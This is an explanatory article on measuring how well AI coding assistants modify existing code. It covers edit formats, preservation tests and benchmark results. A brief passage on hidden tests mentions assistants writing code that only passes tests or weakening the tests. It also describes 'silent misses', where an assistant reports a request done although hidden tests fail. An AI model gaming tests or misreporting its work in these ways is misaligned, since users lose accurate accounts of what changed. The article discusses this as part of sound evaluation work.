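# How reliably AI coding assistants modify existing code, and how to measure it

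## What is an incremental modification task?

In an incremental modification task, an AI coding assistant has to change existing code in a stated way and leave its other behaviour as it was. These assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Users sometimes ask for a new program, but often they want to change one thing about a program they already have, such as a web page or a large application.

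The assistant must make the requested change and keep everything else working, but users usually state only the first requirement. Someone who asks for a new button does not add that the rest of the page should still work, because they should not have to.

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) expresses the single-step form of the task as a function, $M(c, I) \rightarrow c'$, where a model $M$ receives the original code $c$ and an instruction $I$, and returns modified code $c'$. Researchers call this instructed code editing. When a model writes a program from scratch, any code that meets the description is acceptable, and there is no existing code to lose. *SAFEdit* (2026), a study of editing by several cooperating models, also distinguishes modifying existing code from synthesising a new program.

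The existing code $c$ acts as a second specification because it contains everything the user expects to keep. Most of these requirements are unwritten, and the code is far longer than the instruction. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from requests that developers made during their own work. Its instructions average 238 characters, and the code that comes with them averages 5,642.

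### One page, one request, four outcomes

Suppose a small shop's web page is a single HTML file. It has a table of products and prices, with a search box above and a contact form below. As a customer types in the search box, a script hides the rows that don't match. Another script sends messages from the contact form. The owner asks an assistant to "add a button that sorts the table by price".

If the edit is correct, the button appears and clicking it sorts the rows by price. The form still sends, and rows hidden by the search stay hidden because the new script reorders the existing rows.

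The button may also appear but do nothing, because the new script refers to the table by a name that the page does not use. Everything else works as before. This failure is irritating but does little harm, since the owner will notice it on the first click.

The error is harder to spot when the sort script empties the table and redraws every product in price order. This looks correct while the search box is empty. But if a customer types "lamp" and then clicks the sort button, the chairs and desks reappear even though "lamp" is still in the box.

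In the last case, the sort works with or without a search, but the file the assistant returned no longer contains the form's script. The form still appears, but its send button does nothing. An owner who tries the new feature will see nothing wrong, and may find out that the form is broken only from a customer who never got an answer.

Losses like this happen with real models. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) looked at one EDIT-Bench problem that asks for a new method called `save_table`. They read the outputs of the top twelve of the 40 models in the benchmark's published results, which Claude Sonnet 4 led. Five of the twelve had removed an existing method, `print_table`, without being asked to.

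Four tests are enough to tell the outcomes apart:

| State of the page | Click sort: all rows in price order | Type "lamp", click sort: only lamps, in price order | Type "lamp": only lamps | Send the form: message goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Correct edit | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Dead button | fails | fails | passes | passes |
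| Redrawing sort | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Form script lost | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The redrawing sort causes a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before an edit and fails after it. The table used to match the search box and now sometimes does not. A test suite that the owner wrote last year would still pass in full, because the fault shows only after a click on the new button, which did not exist when those tests were written. To catch it, someone has to write a new test that combines the new feature with an old one.

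### Tests for the change and tests for the rest

The two sorting tests fail on the old file and must pass on the new one. The other two pass on the old file and must still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls these two kinds of test FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. It describes SWE-bench, a benchmark of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, where the developers had supplied a fix and tests for each issue. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, check the requested change. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass both times, check that unrelated functions still work, so a plainer name for them is "preservation tests".

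A test that the old code already passes gives no information about the change. Cassano and colleagues therefore checked automatically that the old code failed at least one test in each suite and that their reference solution passed them all. This check is necessary, but it does not guarantee a good test. If the shop happens to list its products cheapest first, the plain sorting test fails before the edit because there is no button, then passes once the edit adds a button that does nothing, because the rows were already in order. To catch this, the test writer has to shuffle the rows.

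Either group of tests is easy to pass alone. An assistant that returns the file unchanged passes every preservation test, and one that replaces the whole page with a new sortable table passes the plain sorting test. SWE-bench therefore counts a problem as solved only if all tests in both groups pass, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

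*SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of larger upgrades, also reports the two pass rates separately. Across most of the models tested, a higher pass rate on the preservation tests tended to go with a lower one on the tests of new behaviour. The paper suggests a trade-off between working on the new task and preserving the old code. Another possible explanation is that some models change very little code, so they break little existing behaviour and add little new behaviour.

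Benchmarks usually prevent the assistant from seeing or changing their tests, because it might otherwise write code that does nothing beyond passing them, or weaken the tests themselves. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) also don't tell the assistant whether its code passed. This lets them count silent misses, which are requests that the assistant reports as done although the hidden tests fail. A silent miss is especially harmful to the shop's owner because nothing prompts a second look.

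Hidden tests are fallible, and some are so strict that they reject valid solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so valid solutions that used another name failed. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a test that looks for a button labelled "Sort by price" when the owner never specified a label.

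Other tests check too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Its auditors again found overly strict tests, but they also found tests with so little coverage that incomplete changes pass. A developer could easily write such a test for the shop by accident. If the sample prices are 20, 30 and 40, a sort that compares prices as text will pass, although it would put 100 before 20.

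A benchmark score alone may understate an assistant's ability because the tests are too strict, or overstate it because they check too little.

Thin tests are most likely to go unnoticed when they are meant to check preservation. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that 59% of EDIT-Bench's low-coverage test suites would not detect changes outside the region the user wanted edited. In one problem, the user asks for dropout, a standard training technique, to be added to a neural network. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that adds them passes even if it also changes the size of the network's filters. Tests of behaviour also cannot show that a model rewrote forty lines when ten would have been enough. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) calls this over-editing and measures it separately from correctness.

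### From one attempt to a score

A model's output varies from run to run. The same request can produce a correct edit in the morning and a redrawing sort in the afternoon, so a single success is weak evidence. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an assistant solves with one attempt each, or equivalently the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Chi and colleagues take it literally and generate one answer per problem. Others run each task several times and average. With $N$ tasks and $n$ attempts at each, of which $s_i$ succeed on task $i$, the estimate is

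$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n}.$$

A model's score on its first attempt can differ noticeably from its average over repeated attempts. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models on chains, which are series of requests where the assistant carries out each request on the code left by the previous one, with eight attempts at every chain. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 46.4% on the first attempt and averaged 51.2% over all eight. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures were almost identical, at 66.8% and 66.7%.

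An average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A pass@1 of 50% could mean that the assistant always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, or that it succeeds half the time on every task. A team would want to treat these two assistants differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two more scores that help: pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an assistant succeeds on a task 75% of the time and attempts are independent, then pass@3 is $1 - 0.25^3$, about 98%, while pass^3 is $0.75^3$, about 42%. For someone who asks once and keeps the result, the relevant score is pass@1.

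### Chat models, editor assistants and agents

Every model needs some software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which supplies it with files and tools and applies its edits. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. Cuadron and Gupta ran all ten of their models in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, which makes the models easier to compare, but the scores may not carry over to the same models inside a commercial product.

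The harness determines how much of the existing code a model can see and whether it can test its changes. A chat model in a browser has almost no harness. The shop's owner pastes in code, reads the reply and copies the new code back by hand. If the owner pastes only the table's code, the model can't delete the form, but it also can't know about the search box.

Editor assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot work inside the program where developers write code. According to *Programming by Chat* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), these assistants can access the surrounding project and edit several files at once. The user typically steers them turn by turn. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take a whole request, then search the project, edit files and run commands until they judge the work complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) contrasts this autonomy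 with autocompletion and with chat assistants that answer once.

The boundary between editor assistants and agents is blurring, since current editor assistants can also run terminal commands. To test the sort button, an assistant must be able to open the page, type "lamp" and click the button. An agent with a browser tool can do this, but it won't necessarily do so.

### How common the task is

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur put instructed code editing at roughly 19% of "real-world coding assistant conversations", citing Cassano and colleagues. But that figure comes from a 2023 count of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Cassano and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chatbots, for formatted blocks of code. Of the 4,188 conversations they found with a code-related request, 831 (19.8%) asked for an edit. The search missed any code that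 users had pasted without formatting. The figure is a reasonable estimate for those chatbots but a poor guide to what people now ask of Cursor or Claude Code.

Tang and colleagues classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. Developers asked to adjust or refine existing code in 24.8% of the messages and asked for something new in 5.9%. In 7.2%, they corrected the assistant after its code ran but didn't do what they wanted, and in 24.0% they reported that something was broken. These shares overlap because a message could have several labels. The sample leans towards small personal projects, and two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor.

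Other collections have a different mix of requests. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains code editors, where bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions with coding agents, 12.1% of prompts asked for new code, 12.1% asked for debugging, and 18.2% asked how existing code works.

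Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Under JetBrains' scheme, the shop's sort button would count as a "new feature" even though it changes an existing page, so the 18.9% must contain many incremental modifications. The users also differ. Slinko and colleagues ran one classifier over their own sessions and three public collections and got a visibly different mix each time, so no single percentage will fit every product. Tang and colleagues' data come closest to a direct comparison of modification and creation, with requests to modify outnumbering requests to create by about four to one.

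Chi and colleagues classified the EDIT-Bench requests as 43% feature additions, 27% feature modifications, 22% bug fixes and 8% optimisations. They had already discarded trivial and purely stylistic requests, so these shares describe only edits substantial enough to test. The shares also depend on the classification scheme. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur sorted the benchmark's 108 core problems with a scheme designed for developers' change logs and classified 36.1% as fixes.

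## How does a model's answer become a change in the file?

A language model produces only text, and the harness has to turn that text into a changed file. For this, the two need an edit format, meaning an agreed way of writing changes down. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, define a format as a pair of functions. Diff describes the difference between the old code $C$ and the new code $C'$, and Patch rebuilds the new code from the old code and that description:

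$$\text{Patch}(C, \text{Diff}(C, C')) = C'$$

In use, the model produces the output of Diff without a finished $C'$ to compare against. It can work out the right change and still write it incorrectly.

The harm from a failed edit depends on whether anyone notices it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures, where the harness rejects an edit and the model can try again, from silent failures, where the edit is applied in the wrong place without an error.

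### Rewriting the whole file

The simplest method is for the model to return the complete file, which the harness saves over the old one. The edit always applies, because the harness doesn't have to locate it in the old code. But the model must reproduce every line that should stay the same.

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of the correct answer could be copied from the input in three collections of small text edits and bug fixes. Depending on the collection, 74% to 98% of the answer's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) belonged to lines already in the input. A model normally still generates these tokens one by one, and it can miscopy any of them.

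A made-up error rate illustrates how the risk grows. Suppose each copied line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out altered, independently of the others. The chance of damaging at least one line in a 5,000-line file is then

$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 39%. For a 100-line page it is about 1%. Real errors probably cluster, so this is only a guide to the effect of length.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models return whole modified files over 20 successive edits, in 52 fields from accounting to music notation. Even the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Code was corrupted much less, and 17 of the 19 models kept Python files essentially intact. The edits came in pairs that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging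 it again, so the losses include editing mistakes as well as copying errors.

Models also produce what Cheng and colleagues describe as "lazy" output, in which an informal placeholder stands in for code that the model did not repeat. In the shop example, the model might replace the contact form script with a comment like "contact form script unchanged". A person would understand the comment, but a harness that saves the reply as it stands deletes the script, and the form stops sending.

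Rewriting is also slow and expensive for long files, since the time and money it takes depend on the length of the file and hardly at all on the size of the change. It can still be a good choice for short files. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), security researcher Can Bölük quotes the makers of Cursor as finding that full rewrites beat diffs for files under 400 lines. Cursor also trained a separate model to merge draft edits into files.

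### Search-and-replace blocks

Instead of returning the whole file, a model can quote the few lines it wants to change and supply new ones. The harness finds the quoted text and swaps it. If each row of the shop's table stores its price in a `data-price` attribute, the sort button needs two blocks, one for the button and one for its script:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
<table id="products">
=======
<button id="sort-price">Sort by price</button>
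<table id="products">
>>>>>>> REPLACE

<<<<<<< SEARCH
</body>
=======
<script>
  document.getElementById("sort-price").onclick = () => {
    const body = document.querySelector("#products tbody");
    body.append(...[...body.rows].sort((a, b) => a.dataset.price - b.dataset.price));
  };
</script>
</body>
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The contact form is safe here, because the model never has to copy it out.

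The quoted text must occur in the file exactly once. If the model misquotes a tag as `<table id="product">` or gets the indentation wrong, the search matches nothing. If it quotes `</script>` to mark where its own script goes, the search matches twice, because the page has one script for the search box and another for the form. Liu found that this ambiguity affects even correct edits. After conversion to search-and-replace form and back, only 81% to 94% of the edits, depending on the collection, reproduced the intended result exactly.

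A strict harness rejects any edit whose search text doesn't appear exactly once in the file, while a lenient one looks for the nearest match. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn. It starts with exact text, later ignores indentation, and eventually accepts a region if its first and last lines match and the region is similar enough to the search text.

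Althoubi compared exact matching with fuzzy matching, which accepts similar text, on 640 edits to 224 Python files. The trials changed indentation and shifted lines to imitate a file that had changed since the model read it. Exact matching succeeded in only 17.6% of these trials, but it never put an edit in the wrong place. Fuzzy matching succeeded in 97.7% and misplaced the other 2.3% without reporting an error. For edits that changed more than one place in a file, fuzzy matching's rate of silent failure rose to 39%.

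Althoubi also built a more cautious version, which requires 90% similarity and a clear lead over the second-best match. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials but applied only about half of the disturbed single-place edits. Because the disturbances were artificial, these rates do not show how often the problem occurs in real sessions. Still, an assistant that can retry is usually better off with a strict harness, since a refusal requires only one more attempt, while a misplaced edit may go unnoticed for weeks.

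Most agents now use some version of string replacement. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that independently developed agents, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and OpenCode, had converged on it.

### Unified diffs

Programmers already have a standard notation for changes, the unified diff, which version-control tools such as Git display. A plus sign marks a new line and a minus sign a removed one. The other lines are context. The same sort button looks like this:

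```diff
@@ -9,3 +9,4 @@
 <input id="search" placeholder="Search products">
+<button id="sort-price">Sort by price</button>
 <table id="products">
   <thead>
@@ -57,3 +58,9 @@
 </script>
+<script>
+  document.getElementById("sort-price").onclick = () => {
+    const body = document.querySelector("#products tbody");
+    body.append(...[...body.rows].sort((a, b) => a.dataset.price - b.dataset.price));
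+  };
+</script>
 </body>
 </html>
```

The first header means that three lines starting at line 9 of the old file become four lines starting at line 9 of the new one. The model has to write these numbers before the lines they describe, and it often gets them wrong.

Wrong line numbers can corrupt a file if the harness applies them without checking. Althoubi tested edits that specify only a line range, such as "replace lines 40–52". After the file had shifted by a single line, 99.1% of these edits silently corrupted it. Unified diffs did much better because they include context from the file. GNU patch, a standard program for applying diffs, checks that context, and in the same trials it rejected the edits it could not place. Edits that identified a function by name changed a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even when the file had not been changed beforehand.

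Bölük proposes a compromise in which the harness shows the model each line with a short tag computed from the line's content. The model then refers to lines by tag. If a line has changed since the model read it, the tag should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of diffs with search-and-replace. It uses 1,000 real edits from open-source projects, 200 in each of five programming languages. In one task, a model gets both the old and new code and has to write the difference. Because it already has the new code, it can fail only at expressing the edit. The table gives the share of edits that reproduced the new code exactly.

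| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Wrong line numbers explain little of this gap, because Glukhov and colleagues ignored the numbers wherever the context was enough to place the edit. They suggest that search-and-replace is easier because each block stands alone, while a diff must have consistent counts and context lines. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, is an exception, so the best format depends on the model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without a reasoning phase, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

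The ranking of edit formats has changed before. In early tests of GPT-4 Turbo with the open-source assistant Aider, switching from search-and-replace to unified diffs reduced unhelpful output and raised scores. Aider still supports 13 formats and chooses one to suit the model.

### Diffs that follow the code's structure

Cheng and colleagues think models struggle with conventional diffs partly because the diffs consist of arbitrary fragments, whereas the models learned from complete, well-formed code. They designed two formats that replace whole units of code. BlockDiff replaces units such as loops, conditions and functions, while FuncDiff replaces mainly functions.

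To prepare training examples, a parser divides the old code into a tree of nested blocks. Each change then expands to the smallest block, or run of neighbouring blocks, that contains it. If that text also occurs elsewhere in the file, the quoted section grows to include its neighbours, and then the enclosing block, until it is unique. Applying the finished edit is an ordinary text replacement, so it needs no parser.

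The AdaEdit method trains a model to choose between a diff and a full rewrite. In each training example, the correct answer is the diff or the complete new file, whichever is shorter.

To compare the formats, Cheng and colleagues trained copies of the same base model, each on a different format. These are the average pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short Python editing and repair tasks:

| Format | How the harness finds the place | Average pass@1 |
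|---|---|---|
| Whole file | not needed | 57.1% |
| Unified diff without context | line numbers | 14.1% |
| Unified diff with context | line numbers | 33.1% |
| Same, with line numbers shown in the input | line numbers | 37.7% |
| Diff with context but no numbers | quoted text | 54.4% |
| BlockDiff | quoted text | 56.0% |
| FuncDiff | quoted text | 57.3% |
| FuncDiff with AdaEdit | quoted text, or a full rewrite | 57.9% |

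The line-number rows are so low partly because the harness in this experiment applied edits by line number without checking the context. A harness that checked it would reject many of the edits that broke files and leave those files unchanged.

AdaEdit with FuncDiff also matched full rewriting on the other two base models, at 52.6% against 52.2% and 64.7% against 63.9%. Cheng and colleagues report that AdaEdit with structured diffs cut latency and cost by over 30% on long code. They measure latency as the number of tokens before the user can see the first usable piece of the edit. The saving was a little smaller on the 80 tasks in Cassano and colleagues' benchmark that have more than 300 tokens of input code, where average output fell 26%, from 648 tokens to 482.

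Three hundred tokens is a very short program, and the largest model trained had 14 billion parameters, so the accuracy result may not hold for large files and frontier models. The training seems to teach something that prompting doesn't. With instructions and one example, GPT-5 picked the more efficient format 56.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the small trained model.

### Edit tools called by an agent

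A coding agent usually edits files by calling a tool. It sends the harness a structured message with the tool's name and arguments, typically a file path, the old text and the new text. The tool often performs a search-and-replace, but calling it adds the risk that the message is malformed.

Newer models can be worse than older ones at calling an edit tool correctly. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, to calls to the edit tool of Pi, an open-source coding agent. Pi rejected these calls, although in the ones Ronacher inspected, the text to be replaced and its replacement were correct to the last byte. The older Claude models he tested did not make this mistake.

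Ronacher could not reproduce the fault with a fresh, simple request. It appeared in longer sessions, and when he continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. A strict mode, which prevents the model from generating fields that the tool doesn't define, removed the problem in his runs. He thinks the newer models make this mistake because Anthropic trained them in a harness like its own Claude Code, which quietly repairs malformed calls, so training did little to discourage them. This is a guess, since Anthropic's training methods are private, but Ronacher did find such repairs in Claude Code's program files.

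Training also affects how other models write edits. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a diff without describing the format, more than half of its answers used OpenAI's own patch format. Other companies' models can often fail when they have to use that kind of format. In Bölük's tests on deliberately introduced bugs, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. Willison (2026), commenting on *Better Models*, asks whether independent harnesses should now offer several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model.

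However, a failed call may not matter much to the final result. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on *EvoWeb*, a benchmark of web applications that grow request by request, and found almost no relationship between failed tool calls and the quality of the finished work. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. They attribute this to the agent seeing the error and repairing the call in its next step, which loses time but not quality. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The count also omits silent failures, because an edit that goes to the wrong place looks like a successful call.

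Recovery also depends on the harness reporting errors accurately. *Inside the Scaffold* describes one agent whose edit tool always returns "File is successfully edited", whatever the model sent, so the model gets no error to react to when an edit fails.

*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent failed edits by separating the reading of code from the editing. An agent normally does both in one long conversation, which fills up with code it no longer needs. In *SWE-Edit*, a helper model called the Viewer reads a file and returns only the parts relevant to the main agent's question. A second helper, the Editor, receives a plain-language instruction and writes the search-and-replace blocks, or rewrites the file if that is easier.

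They tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, three times each, with GPT-5 as the main agent and the smaller GPT-5-mini as both helpers. The share of edits without a format error rose from 93.4% to 96.9%, and the share of tasks solved from 69.9% to 72.0%. Total cost fell by 17.9%. The Editor alone would have raised the cost by 10.1%, because the main agent looked at more code once it no longer had to write the edits.

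With three other main agents, edits became far more reliable, but the agents solved only slightly more tasks. On a sample of 100 tasks, GLM-4.7's edit success rose from 79.6% to 95.9%, and its share of solved tasks rose from 63.3% to 64.9%. Kimi K2 gained 18.3 points in edit success and 2.7 points in solved tasks. These small gains fit the EvoWeb result, since an agent that would have repaired most of its failed edits anyway gains little from avoiding them.

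## How often does a single requested edit succeed?

On EDIT-Bench, whose requests come from developers at work, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result of 2025, getting 64.8% of edits right at the first attempt. The same model repaired about 87.5% of the planted faults in *When Models Edit Too Much*. GPT-5 scored 53% on EDIT-Bench and 88% on Aider Polyglot, an older benchmark. Much of the difference arises because the benchmarks contain different edits and check them in different ways.

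### CanItEdit and Aider Polyglot

Cassano and colleagues released the CanItEdit benchmark in late 2023. Eight experienced programmers wrote its 105 Python problems by hand. Each problem includes a short program (43 lines on average), a reference solution and hidden tests. A third of the problems require a bug fix, a third an improvement to an existing feature, and a third a new feature. In one problem, a class represents the four quarter-turns of a circle, and the model has to make it represent eight smaller turns instead.

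Every problem has a "descriptive" instruction that spells out the change and a "lazy" one that is less than half as long and closer to what people type. GPT-4 solved 63.3% of the problems with descriptive instructions and 52.0% with lazy ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell less, from 48.1% to 42.7%, and the average drop across all the models was 8.7 points. These models are long obsolete, but the comparison is still useful because only the wording of the instructions changed.

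Aider Polyglot grew out of an earlier benchmark for the Aider assistant. According to Aider, that version used 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program. The model received a file of stubs (functions with names but no working code) and a description of what the functions should do. If its code failed the tests, it received the errors and a second try. Claude 3 Opus solved 54.1% of the exercises on the first try and 68.4% after the second.

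Polyglot replaced these with 225 harder exercises in six programming languages. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, at most three of seven leading models had solved each exercise, a choice meant to keep top scores between 5% and 50%. The top score had passed that range by February 2025, when Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reported 64.9%. By June 2026, GPT-5 led with 88.0%, according to Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of the official leaderboard that lists no frontier model from 2026.

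That 88% is the share of exercises solved after the second attempt, when the model has already seen which tests failed, so it is not a pass@1 score, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains. The exercises also do little to test whether a model preserves working behaviour, since a file of stubs contains hardly any to break. A model that scores well can solve a programming puzzle and write the answer into a file in the required format, but it might not leave the shop's contact form alone. Researchers still use both benchmarks, and *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) relies on them for all its tests of editing.

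### Where EDIT-Bench's problems come from

To collect requests that people made for their own reasons, Chi and colleagues wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code that gave developers free access to AI models. Developers highlighted code, typed a request, and either chose between two models' answers or rejected both. In total, 458 developers accepted 2,672 edits.

Most of these never became test problems. Chi and colleagues kept the ones in Python and JavaScript, just over 1,700, then removed near-duplicates, trivial changes and purely stylistic ones, which left about 470. They managed to write workable tests for 109 of those, which became the core set. GPT-4o then translated the problems so that each exists in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Polish, for a total of 545. The project's leaderboard now uses 108 core problems and 540 in all.

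The requests are much rougher than CanItEdit's. One reads "do not use R style, use python style", and others are error messages pasted from the terminal. In problem 45, the whole instruction is "remove". The developer had highlighted nothing, but the file contained two broken functions, `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, and the right response is to fix them.

Five programmers wrote the tests by hand, with instructions to accept any implementation that did what the user meant, and a second programmer reviewed each set. Chi and colleagues had first tried using a coding agent for this. It could install the right packages, but its tests often searched the source code for particular text instead of running the code. Every model scored 0% when graded with a fully automatic version of the process.

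Dropping trivial requests makes the benchmark harder than everyday use, but it also leaves out requests for which the developer accepted neither model's answer, which makes it easier. Developers accepted at least one of the two answers 85.4% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the benchmark's success rate, because it counts a request as a success if either answer was accepted, and a developer may accept an edit before noticing what it broke.

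During the test, a model receives the complete file, the instruction and the highlighted section. It is instructed to change only that section and return the entire file. It gets one attempt and cannot run the code. Returning the whole file avoids failures from malformed diffs, but the model can still spoil a correct change by miscopying other code.

### How the models of 2025 scored

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of the 40 models to score above 60% on the full set, with 64.8%. It scored 66.7% on the core set, where Chi and colleagues' leaderboard shows four more models above 60%. Published summaries of the benchmark variously report one, three or five models above 60%, so readers may want to check which set a quoted figure refers to.

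Small differences between models mean little on a set this size. If the core problems are a random sample of possible edits, the standard error of Claude Sonnet 4's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{108}} \approx 0.045,$$

which gives a 95% range from about 58% to 76%. The translations add few independent observations because they reuse the same code. Even the core problems overlap. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, whose audit of the benchmark appeared in April 2026, found that 31 of the 108 share their code with at least one other problem. Eleven use the same program for loading an image collection, so a model that misunderstands that one program could lose ten points.

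Models did best on bug fixes, with a mean success rate of 52.2%, compared with 44.6% on optimisations and 39.6% on feature additions. Chi and colleagues point out that bug fixing most resembles the tasks in earlier benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Another likely reason is that the model can use an error message to identify the problem, while someone who asks for a new feature leaves many details open. Feature additions, such as the sort button on the shop's page, are also the benchmark's largest category.

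Problems with short instructions were also difficult. Chi and colleagues called a problem hard if at most 20 of the 40 models solved it. The hard problems had instructions nearly five times shorter than the rest, and slightly longer highlighted sections.

Showing a model the highlighted section of code has mixed results. Chi and colleagues tested seven models with and without it. Five improved, by between 0.4 and 3.5 points, while o3-mini fell from 60.0% to 56.3% and Qwen3-Coder from 56.5% to 53.9%. Adding the cursor's position as well raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 53.0% to 56.3%, but GLM-4.6 dropped from 56.5% to 44.8%. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-4.6's drop probably isn't, and it suggests that extra context can mislead a model about what the user wants.

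A high score elsewhere was a poor guide to EDIT-Bench. These five models appear on both leaderboards, though with somewhat different settings:

| Model | EDIT-Bench, full set | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 53.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 52.8% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 49.3% | 86.7% |

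The order is almost reversed here, which is not typical. Chi and colleagues found a weak positive correlation of 0.24 across the 17 models the two benchmarks had in common. The correlation was 0.32 with SWE-bench and 0.11 with the coding part of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With only 17 models, the true correlation between the two benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.65, so they may agree more than 0.24 suggests. GPT-5's results still need some explanation. Chi and colleagues read its failures and found simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation and missed edge cases. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better, at 54.1%.

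Few newer scores exist. A January 2026 copy of Chi and colleagues' leaderboard lists 44 models, none from 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 is still first. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 59.8% on the full set. *SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to rewrite the code in an equivalent form before making the requested change. This training raised the model's core score from 50.9% to 57.4%, four problems more than the 53.7% reached by ordinary training on the same budget. *SAFEdit* reports 68.6% on 445 of the tasks, but its models could see the test results and try again.

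### Which edits are missing

How far these scores apply to other work depends on what the benchmarks contain. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur searched more than 150 code benchmarks for ones with human-written instructions, several types of single-file edits, and automatic tests, and found only two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench.

Over 90% of the two benchmarks' problems are in Python. CanItEdit uses only Python, while about 10% of EDIT-Bench's problems are in JavaScript. Neither includes TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that has become the most-used language on GitHub.

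Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur compared the types of program in EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit with those in Copilot Arena, an earlier project that recorded which code suggestions developers accepted. Work on the front end, the part of a program that users see and click on, made up 20% of the activity in Copilot Arena, but only 10.2% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Server-side work made up 26% of the activity in Copilot Arena, 13.9% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Algorithms make up 68.6% of CanItEdit's problems, while AI and machine learning make up 36.1% of EDIT-Bench, about five times the share in Copilot Arena. These comparisons are rough because Copilot Arena recorded code completions, not requested edits, and an AI model sorted the benchmark problems into categories.

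EDIT-Bench's problems are more heavily Python than the code collected through its extension, which was 43% Python, 21% JavaScript or TypeScript, 18% PHP and 7% HTML. Chi and colleagues excluded PHP and HTML at the start, then lost much of the JavaScript when they wrote the tests. They got 104 problems from 370 selected Python files, but only nine from 100 JavaScript files. They mention that JavaScript environments are hard to set up, which probably explains part of the difference. The benchmark therefore has no problem based on a page like the shop's, a single HTML file with its scripts inside.

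The two benchmarks also contain no documentation updates, routine maintenance, or changes to build or deployment settings. These make up 31.4% of the changes people propose in the public projects that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used for comparison.

It is unclear whether a more representative benchmark would give lower scores. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur suspect it would, because models have seen so much Python in training. But some of the missing edits, such as correcting a sentence in the documentation, are easy.

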